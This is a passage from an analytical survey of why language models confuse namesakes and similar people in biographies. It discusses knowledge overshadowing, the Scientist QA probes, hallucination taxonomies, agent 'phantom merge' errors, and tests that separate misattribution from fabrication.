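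This last group would have contained namesakes if the researchers had left it alone. They drew names at random from 400 first names and 1,000 surnames, which allow 400,000 combinations. Among 10,000 people, the expected number of pairs with the same full name is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \times \frac{1}{400{,}000} \approx 125$$

Requiring unique names removed all of them, so the resulting account of recall describes a world in which every name is a perfect identifier.

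Tests of what existing models remember face the same problem. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how many of 36 models recognize a person, and its prompt adds a description after each name. The description makes the test fairer, but the results don't show what happens when a user gives only the name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), ambiguity was the most common fault among the defective questions. "Norwich" could mean the English city or a town in Vermont, and "St. Lawrence University" could be in New York or Kampala. Such questions are poor tests of knowledge but well suited to studying how models handle shared names.

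*Formality is Favored* (2024) is an exception. It trained models on invented biographies that gave completely different facts for the same name, as biographies of two people would. The researchers treated these facts as conflicting information and tested which version the models would learn. The models preferred facts from formal text with fewer spelling mistakes. If this also applies to real namesakes, models would prefer facts about a Dick Hanley with an encyclopedia article over facts about one whose life appears mainly in forum posts.

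## Why are similar people confused even when their names differ?

Models can confuse people with different names because the other words in a question also activate facts. If those words are strongly tied to one person, the model may name that person and ignore the part of the question that rules them out. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un". DeepSeek-V3, asked who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", named Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

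People make this kind of mistake too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term for cases where a model answers a question wrongly but gets it right when the question is reworded.

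### Common associations suppress rarer ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues had named the effect a year earlier in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). Overshadowing occurs when a question sets several conditions and the model answers as if one were missing. They looked for it in OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each combination of conditions appeared there. The model included a woman when asked to list outstanding male nurses. The training text mentioned female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones. The model also answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity.

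A few chosen examples can't establish a cause, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts. In one case from the 2025 paper, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. After training, models tended to answer "Dubai" for the sixth event too, although no sentence in the training text placed it there. They had attached the answer from one correct statement to the subject of another.

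The researchers measured this with a relative rate:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

In the example, the ratio is how often the model answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event divided by how often it answers "Dubai" for the Dubai events. The division adjusts for models that haven't learned the common answer properly.

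The 2024 experiments tested five models on four kinds of question, about times, places, gender and negation. The training sets contained between 10 and 100 common examples for each rare one, and the error rate rose with this imbalance in every case. For Llama-2-7b on negation questions, the rate was already 72.7% at 10 to 1.

### A law with three variables

The 2025 paper turns this pattern into a log-linear law, which relates the rate to three quantities:

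$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

$P$ is relative popularity, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. $L$ is relative length, the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it from the common case. $S$ is the number of weights in the model. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. Each formula applies when the other two quantities stay fixed.

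Relative length ($L$), the least obvious of the three factors, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it from similar prompts. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the prompt from one about a politician. Zhang and colleagues count one token for that word and six for the rest, so $L$ is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. The model ignores the distinguishing word more easily when more text surrounds it.

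Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in $P$ should add the same number of points to the rate. The 2024 results allow a check. When Llama-2-7b learned where invented events took place, its rate was 51.2% at 10 to 1 and 74.4% at 100 to 1, a rise of 23.2 points. At 50 to 1 the rate should then be

$$51.2 + 23.2 \times \log_{10}\frac{50}{10} \approx 67.4$$

and the measured rate was 67.8%. The fit isn't always this good. For GPT-J-6B, an older open model, the same calculation gives 61.8%, but the measured rate was 52.4%. The line can't continue indefinitely either, since Llama's would pass 100% at about 1,270 to 1.

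The researchers fitted the law by training models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, which let them control all three quantities exactly. They then used the law to predict the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, so a true rate of 50% would typically come out four points too high or too low. That is impressive for a formula fitted to random tokens, but these tests still used invented facts in fixed patterns. It is also hard to count how often a real association appears in a commercial model's training text.

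The law's weakest claim is that larger models overshadow more. The proposed reason is that they generalize common patterns more readily. In the 2024 tests on random sequences, however, the average overshadowing rate for the Pythia models barely changed between 160 million weights (77.3%) and 1.4 billion (78.4%), and reached 82.1% only at 2.8 billion.

The result may also depend on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on similar sequences and measured the rate of overshadowing after every pass through the data. The rate rose at first, then fell as the models learned the rare cases. Larger models began to overshadow earlier but also recovered sooner.

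Larger models seem to recall real facts better. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Across 16 of these models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the quality of the references rose with the size of the model and the amount of published work on the topic. Llama 3.1 405B correctly recalled less famous papers than the 8B version did, with a median of 806 citations compared with 2,419. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other authors rated a sample by hand and agreed with the service 94.4% of the time.

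Both findings can be true, since a larger model may learn many more rare facts and still give a common fact when a rare one is correct. But for someone asking about a little-known person, learning more rare facts probably matters more, because a model can't use a fact it never learned.

### Two scientists and one decisive fact

Yangfan Hu and colleagues studied the same problem with real people in their Scientist QA test, which includes pairs like Fermi and Einstein. They started with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages. They removed the names from their profiles and searched for pairs whose remaining details were most alike, giving less weight to pairs with sparse profiles. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a short biography that broadly fitted both people, then added one fact that excluded one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

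One question describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture and was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

A model might choose wrongly because it doesn't know who won the prize. To check, the researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. They call these yes-or-no questions probes. They tested four models, each at a lower and a higher setting for how much reasoning it does before answering. For DeepSeek, these settings are two versions of the model. All figures in the table are percentages.

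| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Both probes right | Wrong choices when both probes are right | Share of all wrong choices made with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22 | 86.26 | 2.62 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 55.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56 | 79.28 | 6.04 | 45.31 |
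| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15 | 97.74 | 2.59 | 80.43 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26 | 87.04 | 6.25 | 53.00 |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini wrote the questions, so its low error rates should be treated with some caution. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no mistakes.

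Between 36% and 80% of the wrong choices came from models that had answered both probes correctly (last column). Ignorance of both facts explains at most 5.5% of errors in any configuration.

But a model can pass both probes without knowing both facts, because it can guess. If it knows one fact and guesses the other, it will pass both about half the time. Suppose that whenever a model got exactly one probe right, it knew that fact and guessed wrong on the other. Then it would have passed both by a lucky guess about as often, and those lucky passes would include about as many wrong choices as the cases with one probe right. On this assumption, luck could account for 133 of the 159 wrong choices that GPT-5.2 made after passing both probes at the high setting. It could account for all of those made by Claude at the high setting and by DeepSeek's reasoning model, but only 18 of the 74 made by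 Gemini at the high setting.

This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that knows neither fact can also get exactly one probe right by answering "yes" to both. Still, it means that the evidence that models confuse people despite knowing the facts is stronger for some models than for others.

Different models often failed on different questions. 1,489 questions were missed by at least one of the eight configurations, but only ten were missed by all eight, including one that uses an award to distinguish the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold. If the errors were independent, all eight would almost never miss the same question, so these ten probably either involve an association that all the models learned or contain a mistake.

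The researchers also wrote 500 questions each about athletes, musicians and buildings, but published those results only for GPT-5.2. It chose wrongly on 7.2% of the questions about athletes, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings. Its overall error rate on these questions, 11.4%, is close to its rate for scientists, so the difficulty isn't limited to scientists.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 knew the relevant facts in these cases. The researchers report that both probes were right for 425 of the 500 questions in each group, which leaves 75 where at least one was wrong. GPT-5.2 got 87 building questions wrong, so at least 12 of those errors occurred even though both probes were right. For athletes and musicians, the published totals are such that every error could have involved a missing fact.

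### The theory of competing paths

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between two paths, each consisting of a cue in the prompt and what the model does with it. In the Fermi example, the model can respond to "special relativity" by naming the person who formulated it, when it should use the phrase to exclude that person. The incorrect path is far more common in training because texts rarely list physicists who didn't develop relativity.

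The main inequality compares the chances of the wrong and right answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \times \frac{c_s}{c_*} \gtrsim 1$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ are how common the shortcut path and the correct path were in training, and $c_s$ and $c_*$ are the chances that each path, once the model follows it, produces its own answer. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least roughly". If the shortcut was 20 times as common as the correct path and both are equally reliable, the wrong answer is about 20 times as likely as the right one.

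This result depends on an assumption that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a question are the odds beforehand multiplied by the weight of the evidence:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{question} \mid \text{wrong path})}{P(\text{question} \mid \text{right path})}$$

The assumption sets the last factor to 1, but the decisive fact is in the question to change that factor. If the fact makes the wrong path 1,000 times less plausible, odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer become 50 to 1 against it. The theorem therefore shows that a model which ignores the evidence will follow the more common association. This is true but unsurprising, and it is harder to explain why a model would ignore the evidence.

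The conclusion also follows partly from the other conditions. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the more common path and assume that it is at least as reliable as the correct path, so both ratios in the inequality are at least 1.

They acknowledge that the assumption applies mainly when the two candidates rarely appeared together in training. A second version lets the prompt strengthen or weaken each path by a factor of up to $B$. The shortcut still wins if it was more than $B^2$ times as common as the correct path. With $B = 10$, it would need to have been more than 100 times as common. This version is more useful because it lets evidence in the prompt affect the result, but nobody knows the value of $B$ or the real frequencies for these models.

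Models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, although the theory might seem to imply the opposite. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 at its high setting erred on 8.2% of those, compared with 13.5% of the others. All eight configurations showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, and not fame in general.

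The probes give some support for this. Models chose the wrong candidate more often when they had missed the fact that rules it out than when they had missed the fact about the right candidate. For GPT-5.2 at the high setting, the error rate was 46.0% in the first case and 31.8% in the second, but for Claude at the high setting the difference was under two percentage points.

In free answers, popularity does seem to matter. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be more popular than the right ones or to appear more often alongside the subject of the question. This fits an explanation based on associations. But Hu and colleagues couldn't measure the associations in their models' training text, so they could explain almost any pattern of errors by assuming a strong association. They acknowledge that their results don't show that uneven training data is the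 only cause.

### From a choice between two names to a biography

The error rates in Scientist QA aren't estimates of how often models mix people up in ordinary use. The 9,090 scientists form about 41 million possible pairs, and the test uses fewer than 3,000 of the most similar ones. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the error rates may be lower than they would be if models answered freely. But the prompt also supplies the wrong name, which a request for a biography doesn't, and that may raise them.

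Scientist QA also reverses the task of writing a biography, since it gives a description and asks for a name instead of giving a name and asking for the facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the direction and form of a question affect what a model can recall. They asked about facts from Wikipedia in both directions, and models did worse on the reversed questions when they had to answer freely, but not when they could choose from a list.

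Their results also show that a model can store many facts it can't recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when the prompt included the original Wikipedia text leading up to them. Without intermediate reasoning, the same models couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions. A biography needs dozens of facts, and the user doesn't provide a list of options for any of them. A model that passes both probes about Witten and Einstein might still omit the prize from a biography or give it to the wrong man.

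Scientist QA shows that at least some models can have the information needed to tell two people apart and still fail to use it. It doesn't measure how often a detail from one scientist's life would appear in a biography of the other, because the models never write biographies.

Tests with free-form answers provide a little evidence on that point. *FactNet* (2026) asked models about 2,000 facts without giving them documents. In 34% of the wrong answers, the models confused one entity with another, such as a related one with a similar name. The published breakdown doesn't separate identical names from similar ones.

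A model seems to make this kind of error only when it has learned something about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, wrong answers based on real associations made up 14% of Llama 3 8B's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. Another 94% of its answers about the least popular subjects were wrong without such an association. A biography of an obscure person with an unusual name is therefore more likely to contain inventions than facts from a similar person's life.

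### Would a shared name make it worse?

A shared name could change this for obscure people, because it brings in a better-known namesake's associations.

The log-linear law also suggests that shared names increase confusion, although this is inferred from the formula and not shown by the experiments. Counting words for simplicity, the sentence "The swimmer Dick Hanley was born in" has a length of 7. If the coach had been called Tom Baker, the three words "swimmer Dick Hanley" would distinguish the two men, and the relative length $L$ would be 7/3, or about 2.3. Because the coach is also called Dick Hanley, only "swimmer" distinguishes them, and $L$ triples to 7. The law therefore predicts more overshadowing if everything else stays the same.

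In a request that gives only the name, the distinguishing part has no length at all, and the formula requires dividing by zero.

The assumption that weakened the theory of competing paths is reasonable here, because a bare name doesn't indicate which of the people who share it is meant. The model has only the associations from its training to go on, and these can favour the swimmer for one fact and the coach for the next.

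However, once the request includes a description, many namesakes should be easier to tell apart than the pairs in Scientist QA, which Hu and colleagues chose for their similar profiles. The hardest cases should be people who share both a name and a career, such as the two senators named Grundy. Scientist QA couldn't include such a pair in its present form, because the two options would be identical.

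## Is mixing up two people a retrieval error or a fabrication?

How we classify a mix-up matters because each classification suggests a different fix. If the model used the wrong person's record, developers should improve how it finds records. If it invented something, they should train it to say when it doesn't know. If the question could refer to several people, the model should have mentioned the others or asked which one the user meant.

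### The case for each answer

One reason to call a mix-up a retrieval error is that each fact in it may be true of someone with that name. One Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and another died in 1970, so Llama-2 needn't have invented anything when it gave both years to one man. It may have taken a fact from the wrong record, whether a web page or something in its weights. This would also explain why models rarely confused two scientists in Scientist QA once the prompt included both profiles. But the Hanley prompt already had passages about both men, with titles that distinguished them, so the system had found the right records.

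The case for fabrication starts from the biography as a whole. A biography implies something that none of its facts states alone, which is that they all belong to one person. Let $S(x)$ mean that $x$ is a Dick Hanley who swam at the Melbourne Olympics, and $D(x)$ that $x$ is a Dick Hanley who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports

$$\exists x\, S(x) \;\wedge\; \exists y\, D(y)$$

but the biography asserts

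$$\exists x\, \big(S(x) \wedge D(x)\big)$$

which doesn't follow. No such man existed and no source describes him. The Munich judges reasoned in a similar way when they noted that the claim linking the publishers to disreputable firms was in none of the cited pages. However, this standard would turn nearly every false statement into a fabrication, including ordinary slips such as giving Edison credit for Bell's telephone. It also doesn't fit a substitution, because a real person matches the whole account.

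Calling the error a misattribution puts the fault in the link between the fact and the person. The swimmer and the date are both real, but the date belongs to someone else. This explains how a false biography can consist of true facts, and it means a checker can look for evidence about the right person. Misattribution is hard to prove, though, because a date that matches the coach's may not have come from the coach's record. The term also doesn't fit when a user wants a biography of the swimmer but gets an accurate one of the coach, since every fact in it is attributed correctly.

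For that user, the best explanation may be that the model failed to say the question had more than one answer. "Who is Dick Hanley?" has at least two, and the model gave only one, much like the "ambiguous" answers in AmbigDocs. But this doesn't explain merged biographies, which are false whichever Hanley the user meant, or mistakes about someone the question clearly identifies.

More than one of these answers can be true of the same mistake. If a search returns only the coach's pages and the model uses them to fill in the swimmer's biography, a retrieval error has caused a misattribution. But a single detail can't be both misattributed and fabricated, since the model either took 1970 from the coach's life or made it up.

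### How published taxonomies classify mix-ups

Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination, and they have published many ways to classify hallucinations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists "conflation of facts" as a separate kind of factual error, alongside factual contradiction and factual fabrication. The category covers cases where a model blends facts from different contexts, events or sources into what looks like a single story, which describes the Hanley biography well.

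But the same biography would fit two of their other categories. One is misattribution, which they list among errors about references but define to include attributing content to the wrong person. The other is factual contradiction, where their examples include the claim that Edison invented the telephone, which also attaches a true fact to the wrong man.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies confusion between individuals as a "factual inference error", a form of fact contradiction. It reserves fact fabrication for invented entities and for claims about real ones that nobody can confirm or disprove, so a mix-up that reliable sources can refute is not a fabrication. Wikipedia can be used to show that the swimmer didn't die in 1970, so the error in his biography is a contradiction. Oddly, the same error about two people with no public record would count as a fabrication.

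Xu and colleagues also trained a model to detect each type of hallucination, using examples in which GPT-4o had inserted errors into correct text. The model distinguished texts with and without errors 89% of the time. Its F1 score on factual inference errors was 26.9 out of 100, because it often labelled them as no hallucination. They attribute this to gaps in the model's background knowledge. Factual inference errors also include omitted details and reversed causes, so the score doesn't measure how well the model detects confusion between people.

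"Amalgamated hallucination" has two meanings. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2024 for answers that blend several facts even though every statement in the training text is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as wrongly combining facts or conditions within a single prompt, and lists fabricated entities separately. The Hanley biography fits the narrower definition because the prompt contained passages about both men. If Llama-2 had written the same text from memory, it wouldn't fit that definition under a literal reading, because the prompt would have contained little more than a name.

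None of these schemes has a category for an accurate biography of the wrong person. The closest categories cover failures to follow instructions, and Xu and colleagues give a wrong subject as an example, but these categories apply only if the request made clear who was meant. Describing the wrong person would then be a failure to follow instructions and merging two people's biographies would be a factual error, although the same confusion can cause both. Cossio acknowledges that such taxonomies overlap and that the field has no unified framework.

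### Separating borrowed facts from invented ones

A more useful way to classify these errors is to record everything the model read and check where each wrong claim came from. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) did this for AI agents, models that complete tasks in several steps by searching, looking up records and calling other tools. An agent might compare several products and recommend one, or look up several customer records before answering a question about one of them. The "anchor" is the paper's term for the product or record that the final answer is about.

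A claim about the anchor is a "phantom merge" if the anchor's own record doesn't support the claim and the claim meets at least one of three other conditions. In the table's example, a user wants a waterproof jacket, and the agent recommends jacket A after also looking at jacket B.

| Type of error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entity misattribution | Another entity's record supports the claim | The agent gives jacket B's weight as jacket A's |
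| Constraint-to-anchor projection | The claim repeats something the user asked for | The agent describes jacket A as waterproof, though its listing doesn't mention this |
| Anchor-slot fabrication | Neither condition above applies, and the claim contradicts the anchor's record | The agent describes jacket A as green, but the listing says blue and nothing else mentions green |
| Pure hallucination (not a phantom merge) | The claim has no identifiable source and contradicts nothing in the anchor's record | The agent names a designer who appears nowhere |

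In symbols, a claim $c$ about an anchor $a$ is a cross-entity misattribution if

$$\mathrm{Obs}(a) \not\models c \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Obs}(e) \models c \;\text{ for some } e \neq a$$

where $\mathrm{Obs}(e)$ is everything the agent observed about entity $e$, and $\models$ means "supports". This is close to what happened to Hanley. The definition requires that the agent actually saw the other entity's record, so a match with some record elsewhere in the world isn't enough.

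The user's request is another possible source, which the four answers above don't cover. In the Munich and Aachen cases, the search paired a name with a word, such as "scam", that already suggested the accusation. The details came from somewhere else, but the request may have made the system more likely to attach them to that name.

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models on shopping tasks and on customer service tasks for an airline, a telecom company and a retailer. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of runs with at least one phantom merge of any type. The figure in brackets is the percentage of erroneous claims that were cross-entity misattributions.

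| Task | Mixtral-8x7B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5 (4.2) | 0.4 (0.0) | 2.5 (3.6) | 3.1 (69.0) |
| Airline | 34.0 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) | 5.1 (0.0) | 18.6 (26.4) |
| Telecom | 11.7 (0.0) | 0.6 (62.5) | 27.4 (100.0) | 54.1 (100.0) |
| Shopping | 33.0 (10.9) | 41.7 (2.6) | 26.8 (1.6) | 46.8 (29.5) |

Errors occurred in all 16 combinations, with total error rates from 0.4% to 54.1%. Cross-entity misattribution, or confusing one entity with another, was the most common type in only four combinations and didn't occur in five. Almost all of Mixtral's airline errors contradicted the right record without matching another one. In shopping, 63% to 96% of the wrong claims repeated what the user had asked for.

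The mix of types therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Some percentages are based on very few cases, such as Gemma's 0.4% in retail, which represents about four runs.

The shopping rates are less representative than the others because Zhu and colleagues selected 2,000 runs that emphasized several entities, which they describe as enriched for errors. The other three groups each contained 1,000 runs sampled from the normal range of tasks, so the enrichment doesn't explain the lowest or the highest rate. People labelled the shopping errors. GPT-5.6 Astra labelled the rest in two passes, and people audited 50 runs from each combination of model and task.

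Even when Qwen completed a shopping task correctly, its answer contained at least one of these errors 55.6% of the time. A test that checks only whether the agent chose the right product would miss all of them.

### Correcting the claims without changing the subject

Zhu and colleagues also developed a way to detect and correct these errors. The detector examines the vector inside the model just before it writes a value such as a weight or a price. A classifier trained on labelled examples estimates the probability $p$ that the claim is wrong. A second calculation estimates the total probability $\pi$ that the model gives to words related to the attribute in question. The risk score is

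$$B = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log \pi$$

On 274 held-out shopping claims, a randomly chosen wrong claim scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one 96.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An adapted version of FActScore reached only 58.2%, which supports the argument that checking facts one by one misses this kind of error.

The correction step keeps the anchor fixed. If a claim looks risky, the system checks the anchor's record for the right value and substitutes it. If the record has no suitable value, the system can delete the claim. In shopping tasks, this reduced the share of runs with errors from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers kept about 81% as many claims as the originals. In telecom tasks, deleting risky claims without trying to replace them removed more errors, because the system often couldn't find a replacement.

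The 6.2% may be too optimistic. Zhu and colleagues measured the remaining errors with the same detection procedure and only spot-checked the results by hand, so errors the detector can't recognize could still be in the text.

The method could help with merged biographies if the developer has access to the model's internal vectors and the system keeps a separate record for each person. It can't repair a substitution, because it doesn't check whether the agent chose the right anchor. If the agent has chosen the wrong Dick Hanley, the correction step will make the biography more accurate about the wrong man. Zhu and colleagues studied products and customer records and didn't test entities that share a name.

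### Four tests for a mistaken biography

For most biographies, nobody has a complete record of what the model read or learned, but an investigator can still run four tests. The table shows what each explanation predicts if a user wanted a biography of the swimmer and got one that included something false about him or described the coach instead.

| Test | Retrieval error | Fabrication | Misattribution | Unstated ambiguity |
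|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each fact to a source | The wrong facts come from a record about someone else | The wrong facts match no record | The wrong facts match a namesake's record | All the facts fit one real person |
| Add "the Olympic swimmer" to the request | The model uses the right record | The model still invents details | The coach's facts may remain | The model describes the swimmer |
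| Ask about each man's facts separately | The answers are right if the new questions lead to the right records | The answers are still wrong | The answers are right, though the biography was wrong | The answers are right for both men |
| Request the biography many times | The same wrong record keeps appearing | The details change each time | The details switch between the two men's real ones | Each version describes one man or the other |

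No single test can settle whether a mix-up is a retrieval error or a fabrication. If adding a detail to the prompt improves the answer, the detail may have led the model to a different record, or it may have told the model for the first time which person the user means. Separate questions can also give the model clues that the biography request lacked, and the model can answer some of them correctly by luck, as the Scientist QA probes showed.

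Asking a model the same question several times can help identify fabrication, because invented details often vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, years and universities. Only ChatGPT named the right university, and none gave the right title or year.

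Consistent answers can still be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. If a model judged its two answers inconsistent, it withheld both. The published scores make it possible to calculate how many wrong answers survived this check:

$$\text{wrong answers} = \text{accuracy} - \text{score with one point off per error}$$

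Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the questions for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a third of the errors remained for the first three models, and about two thirds for Claude. A stable wrong answer could come from another person's record, but it could also come from any strong association or from a guess that the model tends to repeat.

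### When an invented fact matches someone by chance

Tracing seems the most direct test, but it becomes less reliable as the number of people with the same name grows. Suppose a model invents a detail about a man who has 20 namesakes, and each namesake has a 5% chance of matching it. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

so an investigator would find a supposed source for the invention 64% of the time. A vague detail such as a common profession could easily match one person in 20.

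A match under these conditions is weak evidence. Suppose that before tracing the detail, an investigator thinks it equally likely that the model copied or invented it. A copied detail will always match, and an invented one will match 64% of the time. After finding a match, the probability of copying is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.64} \approx 0.61$$

which is only slightly better than the initial 50%.

Precise details are much stronger evidence. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, an invented day and month has about a 5% chance of matching at least one of 20 namesakes. If the model also gives a year and the possible years span a century, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The Hanley biography gave the coach's full date of death, so a coincidence would be very unlikely even if his page had not been among the sources.

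Several facts about the same namesake are also better evidence than one. If each invented detail has a 5% chance of matching any given namesake, two invented details will both match the same person among the 20 only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the details are independent, which isn't always true. A model that has invented a career in medicine will probably invent a medical degree too, and the two will match any doctor with that name.

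Failing to find a source doesn't prove that the model invented the fact, because the information could have come from a forum post or local newspaper that the investigator missed. This is especially a problem when checking claims about obscure people, who are also the people models have the least information about.

### What the tests suggest about substitution and merging

In a pure substitution, all the facts fit one real person, so the model probably didn't invent them. The request may also be ambiguous. For example, GPT-3.5 had a question that fitted either of two senators, Felix and Joseph Grundy, and documents about both, but it answered only for Felix. The answer was true of him, but it should have mentioned Joseph too. A search engine couldn't have prevented this omission, because the model already had documents about both men.

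The trombonist Abe Lincoln is a different case, because asking about his instrument ruled out the president. A system that answers from the president's page has made a retrieval error. "Substitution" therefore describes the result the reader sees, while the cause depends on how much the user specified and which records the system had.

Adding a detail about the person often prevents a substitution. In the experiment with celebrity names, all three models followed the text when it clearly described someone other than the celebrity. But some answers in Scientist QA were about the wrong person even though the question included a fact that identified the right one. Ambiguity in the question can't explain those errors.

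Chiang and Lee's annotators have already run a version of the tracing test on biographies that merge people, by looking for the unsupported facts on the namesakes' pages. In Llama-2's biographies, 21.6% of the facts were unsupported. About three quarters of those (16.4% of all facts) were on a namesake's page, and so were true of someone else with the same name.

The same calculation gives 78% for ChatGPT and 52% for Tulu. These figures are approximate because the annotators often disagreed about individual facts. Chance can explain few of the matches, though, because the models were writing from passages that covered only about two people per name. In merged biographies based on documents, most of the errors are best described as misattribution, and the rest are probably fabrication or careless reading.

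Tests with separate questions support this, though less directly. In AmbigDocs, GPT-4 found more of the right answers when it received one namesake's passage at a time than when it received them together, but some of that difference came from GPT-4 leaving people out rather than mixing them up.

There is much less evidence about biographies that a model writes from memory. Nobody can list everything it learned about a name, chance matches are harder to rule out, and no published study appears to combine these four tests on namesakes. If the false detail is vague and appears only once, we may not be able to tell whether it came from another person's life.

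### Is a careless choice of person a kind of fabrication?

A model that describes one Dick Hanley without asking which one the user means is guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of testing models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, "I don't know" or a request for clarification, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits uncertainty. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests, nine of which used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know".

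They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

This scoring also works for names. Suppose half the people who ask about Dick Hanley want the swimmer. Under ordinary scoring, describing the swimmer earns half a point on average, and asking which Hanley the user means earns nothing. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake loses three points, so describing the swimmer earns −1 on average and asking becomes the better choice. If 95% of people who ask about Michael Jordan want the basketball player, describing him still earns 0.8 points on average, so the model should answer without asking.

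A careless choice of person may be a form of fabrication, since in both cases the model presents a guess as knowledge. An example from the 2026 paper seems to support this view. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. They write that the models "fabricate" answers where a reliable assistant would admit ignorance or ask for context. ChatGPT first said that the meaning depends on context and then gave a wrong one, so a model can evidently acknowledge that a name is ambiguous and still invent an answer.

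But the chatbots' answers were false, while an accurate biography of the coach is true of a real person. The 2025 paper also draws this distinction. It defines an error by the prompt and the response alone, so a response isn't an error just because the user privately meant something else. Its example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. By this definition, an accurate biography of either Hanley is a valid response to a prompt that gives only the name. A merged biography is an error, because the paper counts any biography containing a falsehood as an error.

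The same paper explains why some of these guesses must fail, using a very simple model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should come next. If this sentence and the same one about a man are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

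A modern model can use the rest of a sentence to tell the two men named Dick Hanley apart, but not when the request contains only the name. If half the users want each man, a model that always describes the same one will give half of them the wrong man, however much it has learned. It can make this mistake without inventing anything.

A careless choice and a fabrication can therefore have the same cause and still be different mistakes. Rewards for guessing explain merged biographies less well, because Llama-2 could have earned credit for an accurate biography of either Hanley, and combining them made the biography worse. Such rewards might matter if a model has no death date for the swimmer but has been trained to give a complete biography.

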